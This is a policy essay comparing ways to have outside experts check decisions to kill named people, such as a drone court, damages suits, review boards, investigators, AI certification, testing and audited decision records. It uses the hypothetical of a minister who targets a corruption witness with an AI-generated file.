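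The December draft calls for each state to investigate "incidents" that may involve violations through its own internal mechanisms. A strike on a school would obviously count as an incident, but a drone strike that kills its intended target may look like a success, especially if the only people who know the man's real identity are the ones who wanted him dead. The draft also obliges states to prevent and suppress violations by anyone under their jurisdiction. This could in principle lead to a minister's trial, but each state would decide who starts the case.

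The December draft does not provide for an outside reviewer or address how officials choose named people. Nothing in the chair's or the delegations' accounts of the September report suggests that states added either provision, and they seem to have weakened the text on accountability. When in den Bosch presented the revised text on 3 September, he said he had cut an accountability paragraph to its essence, "without dictating or interfering in internal matters". Mexico later regretted the weak result on accountability and traceability. Traceability might at least have let an investigator find out who entered the witness's identity and when.

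The September report may not cover the minister's drone. Before its adoption, in den Bosch recorded how the group understood the characterisation. He explained it broadly in one respect, saying that it depends on what a weapon can do, not on the purpose its designers had in mind. He also said that limiting a weapon to a category of targets, within which it decides what to attack, does not take it outside the characterisation. He contrasted such a category with a "specific group of targets" that the people planning or carrying out the attack have themselves determined, such as a particular enemy formation. This implies that a weapon used against a specific group chosen by people falls outside the characterisation.

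A single named man is as specific as a target can be. If that reading is right, the text does not cover the drone because the minister chose the victim personally, much as the drone might be exempt from senior review under the Pentagon's directive. The same doubt arises here as under the directive, because the drone still has to identify the man in the street. The chair's explanation does not resolve that doubt.

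The requirement for control and human judgment also seems to cover only armed conflict. In den Bosch described its purpose as compliance with "international law applicable in armed conflict". Britain had read out that phrase as possible wording, building on an American suggestion. The phrase leaves open who decides whether a conflict exists. The president made that decision in the case of the American boat strikes, and it was the most important decision in the dispute over them.

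Two proposals that states left out would have come closer to addressing the problem. The United States proposed "good faith human judgement and care", the only wording in the debate that concerns motive, and the minister plainly fails that standard. But the United States offered it as a flexible standard for commanders and did not propose that anyone check their good faith. The ICRC's proposed ban on autonomous weapons aimed at people would outlaw the minister's drone regardless of what was in the file. But the minister could then use a drone with a human pilot and approve the strike in person, as in the original example.

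## Proposals for outside experts to check decisions to kill

Unlike a rule about weapons, a reviewer outside the minister's chain of command might save the corruption witness, if the reviewer could read the file before the strike and delay the strike. American senators and lawyers proposed several such reviewers around 2013, when the Justice Department's white paper on al-Aulaqi leaked. The spread of AI in targeting has since led to proposals for experts to examine the software.

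### A special court to approve names

The best-known proposal is a court that must approve each named target before an attack. Senators discussed it in February 2013 at the hearing on John Brennan's nomination to lead the CIA, according to Reuters' *Support grows for U.S. “drone court” to review lethal strikes* (2013). They modeled it on the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, where federal judges have decided in secret since 1978 whether the government may spy on particular people. Brennan called the idea "worthy of discussion" but said that courts traditionally judge guilt rather than prevent imminent threats. Senator Angus King replied that judges also approve search warrants, as Mother Jones' *Senator* (2013) reported. President Obama said that year that such a court would raise serious constitutional issues, and Congress never created it.

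The experts would be federal judges, whom a president cannot dismiss. They would read the agency's file, usually when officials proposed to add someone to the target list, and could refuse to approve the addition.

Jeh Johnson, a former Pentagon general counsel, considered which of the government's conditions for killing an American a judge could usefully review. In *Jeh Johnson Speech on "A 'Drone Court'"*, Johnson (2013) would leave compliance with the law of war to the commander. He thought that whether a threat was imminent and whether capture was feasible changed too quickly for a court, and he had seen the feasibility of capturing one person change several times in a night. That left only whether the person was a senior al-Qaeda leader plotting to kill Americans. Johnson doubted that this question alone justified a new court, although the witness's life depends on it.

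Critics worried most that judges would lend their authority to killings without checking them properly. Only the government would appear in court, and Johnson expected the judges to approve almost every application. In *Drones and the War on Terror*, his testimony to a House committee, the law professor Vladeck (2013) warned that judges would approve even doubtful cases, because a wrong refusal might let an attack happen. Their approval would make a strike look lawful when a later court might have condemned it. Vladeck also saw a constitutional problem, because American federal courts decide disputes between opposing parties. Search warrants fit that rule because the person searched can usually challenge the search later.

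The National Interest's *A Killing Court* called the surveillance court a successful model, but that court has made serious mistakes. Starting in 2016, it let the FBI monitor Carter Page, an adviser to Donald Trump's campaign, based on applications that contained flimsy and inaccurate evidence, according to Fox News' *GOP rips FISA court for tapping ex-Biden ‘disinformation’ lawyer*. The Justice Department's inspector general, who could read the FBI's files, later found 17 significant errors or omissions. An FBI lawyer pleaded guilty to altering an email about Page. The judges caught none of this because they saw only what the FBI chose to show them.

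The law professors Amos Guiora and Jeffrey Brand proposed a court in which a lawyer with a security clearance would argue for the target, according to a critical reply in Just Security. The lawyer could point out gaps in the file but could not question the target about his movements. The surveillance court can already call on outside lawyers to argue against an application, and politicians now disagree over who should pick them. Republicans objected when the judges chose Jennifer Daskal, who had ties to a Biden administration board on disinformation. Senator Chuck Grassley wants Congress to have a say, and either arrangement is safer than letting the agency under review choose the lawyer who argues against it.

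Secrecy is a weaker objection, since judges in Washington already handle highly classified files. The court's scope is a harder problem. Johnson hoped that a court covering only American citizens would have less than one case a year, but other countries would ask why their citizens deserved less protection. If the court covered every target away from a battlefield, a judge would have to be at the Pentagon almost full time.

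Johnson also noted that extra requirements for striking known individuals give the military a reason not to find out who its targets are. The boat strikes that began in 2025 did not require the military to know the names of the people aboard, so a court that approved targets by name would never have reviewed those strikes.

### Damages suits after a strike

Vladeck preferred to let the dead person's relatives sue in an ordinary federal court. Congress would create the claim, override the state secrets privilege and officials' immunity, and set rules for handling secret evidence. Lawyers with security clearances would represent the family, as they do prisoners at Guantanamo Bay. The judge would examine whether the person was a lawful target, the threat was imminent and capture was possible. The agency's own review of the strike could go into the classified record.

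Most of these questions are easier to answer after the fact, when nobody is waiting for permission to fire and both sides can argue from a full record. Judges already decide whether police officers shot someone in lawful self-defence.

The damages could be nominal, because Vladeck mainly wanted rulings that would make later officials hesitate. The United States would take the place of defendants who had acted in good faith as part of their jobs. A minister who killed for private reasons should not qualify for that protection. But under the existing law Vladeck used as a model, the attorney general first certifies whether an officer was acting within the job, so a government could try to shield the minister until a judge overruled it. Vladeck also accepted that the president might have an immunity that Congress cannot remove.

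A lawsuit cannot save the first victim, and Defense One's *The United States Needs a Drone Board* (2015) called review after a mistaken killing "cold comfort". Families abroad may also lack the means to sue or be unable to prove who fired. Vladeck conceded that no payment makes up for a death and called the idea a "least-worst solution". A lawsuit's advantage over the special court is that someone who knew the dead person helps to argue the case, so the witness's brother could tell the judge about the corruption trial.

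### A review board inside the executive

Neal Katyal, a former acting solicitor general, thought judges were the wrong people for targeting decisions. He proposed a "national security court" within the executive branch where "Experts, not generalists, would rule," as quoted by the law blog Volokh Conspiracy. Expert lawyers would argue both sides and swap sides every few years, according to the passage quoted by Reason. The president's most senior security advisers would decide, in writing if possible, and their decisions would later go to the congressional intelligence committees. The president could overrule the advisers, according to Goldsmith (2013) in *Neal Katyal on a Drone “National Security Court” Within the Executive Branch*.

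Katyal's lawyers might well notice when the evidence against a target is weak. But the final decision would rest with largely the same officials who already approved names, so they would be reviewing their own decisions. Alberto Gonzales, a former attorney general, suggested a tribunal of military officers instead. Its decisions would bind the executive, and an advocate could call witnesses for the target.

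The Defense One article describes a more independent board. David Medine, who then chaired the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, wrote it with Eliza Sweren-Becker, an intern there. They wanted that board, a bipartisan agency that examines counterterrorism programmes, to review plans to kill American citizens:

1. The agency notifies the board as soon as it nominates an American.
2. In the rare cases where a warning is practical, the target can appear or send a lawyer. Otherwise a staff attorney with the whole file, kept apart from the board's deliberations, argues for the target.
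3. The board asks whether it is nearly certain that the person is an operational leader of an enemy group and poses an imminent threat.
4. It advises the president, who may ignore the advice.
5. Once a year it publishes how many cases it heard, how often it advised against a strike and how often the president followed its advice.

The board's members would not come from the military or the intelligence agencies, which makes them more neutral but less likely to recognise a bad informant. Medine and Sweren-Becker argued that they would feel less pressure to approve than a judge would, because their advice would not be final. This reasonably answers the worry about rubber-stamping, but it also means the board could not stop a killing. If a president habitually ignored its advice, its yearly figures would show this only after people had been killed.

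The board they chose has since proved easy for a president to disable. Trump removed two of its Democratic members in early 2025. The chair also left, and The Record reported that the one remaining member, a Republican, could not open or close projects alone. A judge ordered the two reinstated that May, but the D.C. Circuit appeals court suspended the order on 1 July in *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* (2025). Their lawyer was still arguing in November 2026 that Congress had meant the board to be independent, according to Mathur-Ashton (2026), in *Privacy Board Dems Say Congress Blocked Firing By Trump*.

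The Supreme Court made outside experts' position harder on 29 June 2026, when it ruled in *Trump v. Slaughter* that Congress could not protect members of the Federal Trade Commission from dismissal at will. The same probably applies to any board that wields executive power, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). Days later, Trump fired two members of the Election Assistance Commission, which guides states on running elections, and a third resigned, leaving it empty. A White House official cited the ruling, according to Scripps News' *Trump removes remaining members of the federal Election Assistance Commission*.

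A board that only gives advice can still argue that it does not wield executive power, but that argument would be very hard to make for a board that could veto a strike. In the United States, the more power a board has to stop a killing, the more easily the president can probably fire its members. Congress could require a quorum or the consent of a member from the minority party, two procedures the Research Service suggests for such agencies generally. The president could respond by leaving the seats empty, unless the law also made listings invalid without the board's review. Defenders of presidential power would certainly challenge such a law.

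### Committees of legislators with security clearance

Legislators do not depend on the president for their jobs. In the United States, the intelligence committees also have staff who work full time on secret programmes. Dianne Feinstein, who chaired one of the committees, said in 2013 that the CIA let her staff monitor its drone programme, according to AP's *Top lawmakers consider new court to monitor drones*. Legislators and their staff know politics better than judges or analysts do, and might recognise a witness's name from the news.

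Congressional committees mostly examine strikes afterwards, and only with what the agencies give them. The administration briefed some committees before the strike on al-Aulaqi, but Medine and Sweren-Becker pointed out that outsiders did not know who attended, when the briefings took place, or whether members had a chance to respond. In the House Judiciary Committee's *Drones and the War on Terror*, one witness favoured keeping any review inside the executive, with "appropriate notice to Congress". Legislators would then learn about a killing but could do little about it.

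A legislative committee can withhold money, change the law and question officials, but it cannot order a pilot to turn back. Secrecy limits these powers further, because members may be unable to tell voters what they have learned. Nobody can prosecute American legislators for what they say in the chamber, but a senator who revealed a secret strike there might lose access to later secret files.

Party loyalty is the bigger weakness. Party leaders choose most committee members, and if the minister's party holds the majority, its members may not want to look closely. A rule that let the minority demand a file would help. It would also help to send the committee the evidence when officials put a person on the target list, instead of a summary after the strike.

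### Independent investigation of deaths

Investigators of civilian harm start with the body and work back to the decision to kill. They include forensic doctors, weapons specialists, satellite image analysts and interviewers who speak the local language. The Minnesota Protocol, a United Nations manual revised in 2016, calls for investigations of suspicious deaths to be prompt, thorough, independent and transparent.

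Such a team can learn things that no official wrote down. The witness's neighbours could explain why he went to the prosecutor's office twice a week, and his lawyer could produce his statement. The team cannot prevent the strike, but its findings could support a prosecution, a lawsuit or a change in the rules.

Governments can object that outside investigators would endanger sources, and investigators may be unable to reach a site in enemy territory. If the state withholds its file on the target, investigators can show that a civilian died but not why anyone thought he was a fighter. A team with security clearances could examine both the site and the file, and publish a report that leaves out the sources' names.

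Israel's commission on the Shehadeh strike saw secret material, but the prime minister chose its members, and it reported more than eight years after the strike. A law could address both problems by letting a court or the legislature appoint the investigators and by setting a deadline that runs from the day of the strike.

### Certification before purchase

These reviewers all examine people's decisions. If software helped choose the target, somebody also needs to know how well the software works. In *The End of the Loop*, DiNapoli (2026), an Army lawyer, writes that existing American policy leaves a gap for AI used in target development. DiNapoli argues that the Pentagon should establish human control at several stages of an AI system's development and use, instead of asking whether a person is in the loop at the end.

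Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) proposed checking systems earlier, by requiring a supplier to show that its system met standards for privacy, robustness, oversight, verification and explainability before the Pentagon awarded a contract. A required document called a model card would list the training data and its gaps, the conditions in which testers had validated the system, its known failures and the uses for which it was not certified. AI engineers would do most of the examining.

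Maven's image recognition was first trained on pictures from the Middle East, so it was of little use when the military used it in Ukraine after Russia's invasion, until new satellite images filled the gap in its training data. A model card could have warned users of this limit beforehand.

Delay is a weak objection here, because certification does not hold up any strike. Capture is a stronger objection, because ARI does not set up outside testers, so the supplier and the office that wants the product might fill in the card themselves. Software also changes after purchase, and an outdated certificate can be worse than none if it makes users trust the current version. The engineers also never see the names of targets, so a certified program could still produce a file on the witness.

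ARI also wants a minimum of five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon attacks, with waivers and an exception for urgent defence. Based partly on research on drivers in automated cars, ARI concludes that people build almost no useful awareness in under three seconds and gain less after about seven. Five seconds might be enough time for an operator to notice a bus, but not to ask who wrote the file on the target.

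### Independent technical testing

Testers who work for neither the supplier nor the ministry could try to make the system fail. They would give it cases with known answers, including people who look suspicious for innocent reasons. They would also copy an enemy's methods. ARI describes attackers corrupting training data so that a model mistakes civilian vehicles for military ones, and researchers who stuck tape on a stop sign so that a model misread it as a speed limit sign.

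Testers need many cases to show that a system's error rate is low. If a system makes no mistakes in *n* independent cases, testers can be 95 per cent confident that its true error rate is below roughly 3/*n*. At that level of confidence, they would need about 300 cases without a mistake to rule out an error rate above 1 per cent, and about 3,000 to rule out one above 0.1 per cent. The result holds only for cases like those in the test.

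The ministry can clear evaluators to see secret data, as it already does for its contractors' engineers, although it will say the data are too secret to share. The evaluators should keep their test cases from the supplier, which could otherwise train the system to pass. Somebody other than the supplier, such as the legislature, needs to pay them, because evaluators who depend on the supplier for their next job have a reason to be lenient. They can block a system only if the law makes its use depend on their approval. Like the certifiers, they would not normally review individual names.

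### Decision records open to auditors

A record of each decision would help nearly every other reviewer. An article on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional discussion site, describes a commander who receives a recommendation from an ally's AI at 2:47 in the morning, with a confidence score of 0.94. The commander has 90 seconds to decide, and the legal officer has 30 of those. The article suggests that the operator read out the recommendation, the score, the model's name and any warning about its data, and that the commander acknowledge each one. A second officer would have to agree to the riskier strikes. Afterwards the unit would record the model, the score, the checks and the warnings.

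Those records would stay inside the army, where a dishonest superior might change them. Software can make such changes hard to hide by computing a short code, called a hash, from each entry and the previous entry's code. Every evening the ministry sends the latest code to an outside body, such as a court. If someone later alters the date on which the minister added a name, that entry's code changes, and so do all later codes, which no longer match the court's copy. The codes do not reveal the text, so sending them discloses no secrets.

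Auditors, who might be former investigators and data specialists, would open the record after a complaint or when they picked a case at random. They could show who asked for a file, when they asked, and the software's output before anyone edited it, but they could not stop a strike.

An accurate record of decisions to kill can still contain officials' lies, and a minister can give orders privately without recording them. Unrecorded orders would be less useful if weapons could not fire at a target without a complete entry in the record. The auditors would also need a legal right to read the record, and someone other than the minister would have to appoint them.

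### How the designs compare

The table assumes that each design works as its supporters intend.

| Design | Independence | Access | Expertise | Speed | Power over a strike |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Special court | High; judges have life tenure | The agency's file | Law and evidence | Days or weeks, before listing | Can refuse a name |
| Damages suit | High | Full record, if Congress overrides state secrets | Law, with two sides arguing | Years | None beforehand; can rule it unlawful |
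| Executive board | Low if the president can fire members | Full file | Law, with help from staff | Days or weeks, before a strike | Advice, or a decision the president can overrule |
| Legislative committee | Fairly high, but partisan | Whatever agencies hand over | Politics and some intelligence | Usually afterwards | None directly; controls money and law |
| Investigation of deaths | Depends on who appoints it | Site and relatives; files if the state agrees | Forensics, weapons, interviewing | Months or years | None; can lead to charges |
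| Certification | Low if the buyer certifies | Documents about the software | AI engineering | Before purchase | Can block a product, not a name |
| Technical testing | High if someone else pays | The working software | AI evaluation | Before use and after updates | Can block a product if the law says so |
| Records and auditors | Depends on who appoints them | Every logged step | Auditing and data | Records at once, reads later | None; exposes what happened |

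Only the special court would be both strongly independent and able to reject a proposed target, but it would also see the least of the facts. The investigators who would learn the most about the witness would start their work only after he had been killed.

### One name and one AI-generated file

Suppose the minister asks an AI program to assemble a file on the witness. It returns four pages that describe him as a courier for a bomb-making cell, quote an informant, give him a score of 94 out of 100 and class him as taking a direct part in hostilities. The minister adds his name to the list. The file has four faults:

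- Forged source: one of the minister's aides wrote the informant's report.
- Model error: the score depends on his visits to a street where the cell meets. The prosecutor's office is on the same street.
- Wrong legal category: his shop did sell the cell food, and the program treats that as fighting.
- Political motive: he had agreed to testify 11 days before the minister asked for the file.

Nobody has tested such reviewers on a case like this, so the ratings below are judgements.

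| Expert | Forged source | Model error | Wrong category | Political motive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge who hears only the government | Unlikely | Unlikely | Likely | Unlikely |
| Law-of-war specialist | Unlikely | Unlikely | Very likely | Unlikely |
| Intelligence analyst with the raw reports | Likely | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| AI evaluator | Unlikely | Likely | Possible | Very unlikely |
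| Legislator or committee staff | Unlikely | Unlikely | Possible | Likely, if they see the name |
| Civilian-harm investigator, after the strike | Possible | Possible | Likely | Likely |
| Auditor of the decision record | Possible | Possible | Unlikely | Likely |

The analyst would ask who met the informant, where, and what else he had reported. The analyst would find no meeting and no earlier reports, but would need access to the original documents to do so. An AI program may repeat one forged report in several summaries, so a reader who sees only the file could mistake it for several sources that agree.

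The evaluator would run the program again without the location data and see the score fall sharply. The evaluator would also explain that a score of 94 out of 100 does not mean a 94 per cent chance of being a fighter, which a judge or a minister could easily miss. Suppose a city has 100,000 men, 500 of whom belong to armed groups. If the software gives a high score to 90 per cent of the members and 1 per cent of the other men, it flags 450 members and 995 others, so fewer than one in three of the men it flags is a member.

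The law-of-war specialist doesn't need the raw reports or the software to see that selling food is not fighting. But if the forged report also included a claim that the man had carried detonators, the specialist would probably accept the category and approve the strike.

The auditor would notice that the minister searched for the man's name before any software or analyst had flagged him. This timing gives the auditor a reason to ask questions, but it does not prove a motive, because an honest official might have done the same after a tip.

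To stop this strike, at least one reviewer has to find one of the first three faults in time and have the power to act on it. A strike is harder to stop if the minister picks a real enemy commander because of an old grudge, because the sources, the score and the category may all be sound. Only someone who compared that commander with the ones the minister passed over, probably an auditor or a committee, would notice anything odd.

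### Planned strikes and urgent ones

Supporters of the special court did not mean it to rule on every strike. King called an immediate strike "a commander in chief job", according to Roll Call's *Lawmakers Debate Oversight of Drone Strikes* (2013). Medine and Sweren-Becker made a similar exception for attacks that were nearly certain and about to happen.

Vladeck thought such exceptions would cover so many cases that the rule would hardly matter. Opinio Juris' *These Aren’t the Courts We’re Looking For* (2013) explains why the problem is inherent. On the ordinary meaning of "imminent", a country may kill in self-defence only when there is too little time for a hearing. A government with months to spare would have trouble calling the threat imminent.

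The decision should be divided between an outside reviewer and the commander. Officials often have weeks or months to establish who a person is and what that person has done, as they did with al-Aulaqi. In that time, an outside reviewer can examine identity, sources, software and legal category, and can refuse the listing. The commander, with a military legal adviser, has to judge on the day whether the threat is imminent, whether capture is possible and who is nearby, because these can change within the hour. Chesney (2013), in *Drones and the War on Terror*, saw room for judges to play a narrow and carefully limited role on similar terms.

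Experts cannot check every decision to kill in advance, because some of the people killed will never have been on a target list. If a man is driving a truck bomb towards a barracks, the soldiers must decide at once, and experts can only examine the record and the site later. Surveillance law also lets the government act first in an emergency and apply to the court afterwards, but the judge can still order the surveillance to stop, whereas a later review cannot reverse a killing. The review after an urgent killing should start automatically, because the dead person cannot ask for it.

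The official who wants a strike will usually be the one who calls it urgent, but reviewers can check that claim against the decision record. For example, a minister might order an emergency strike tonight on a witness who sleeps at the same address every night and is due in court in three weeks. Reviewers could see from the record how long the witness had already been on the target list.
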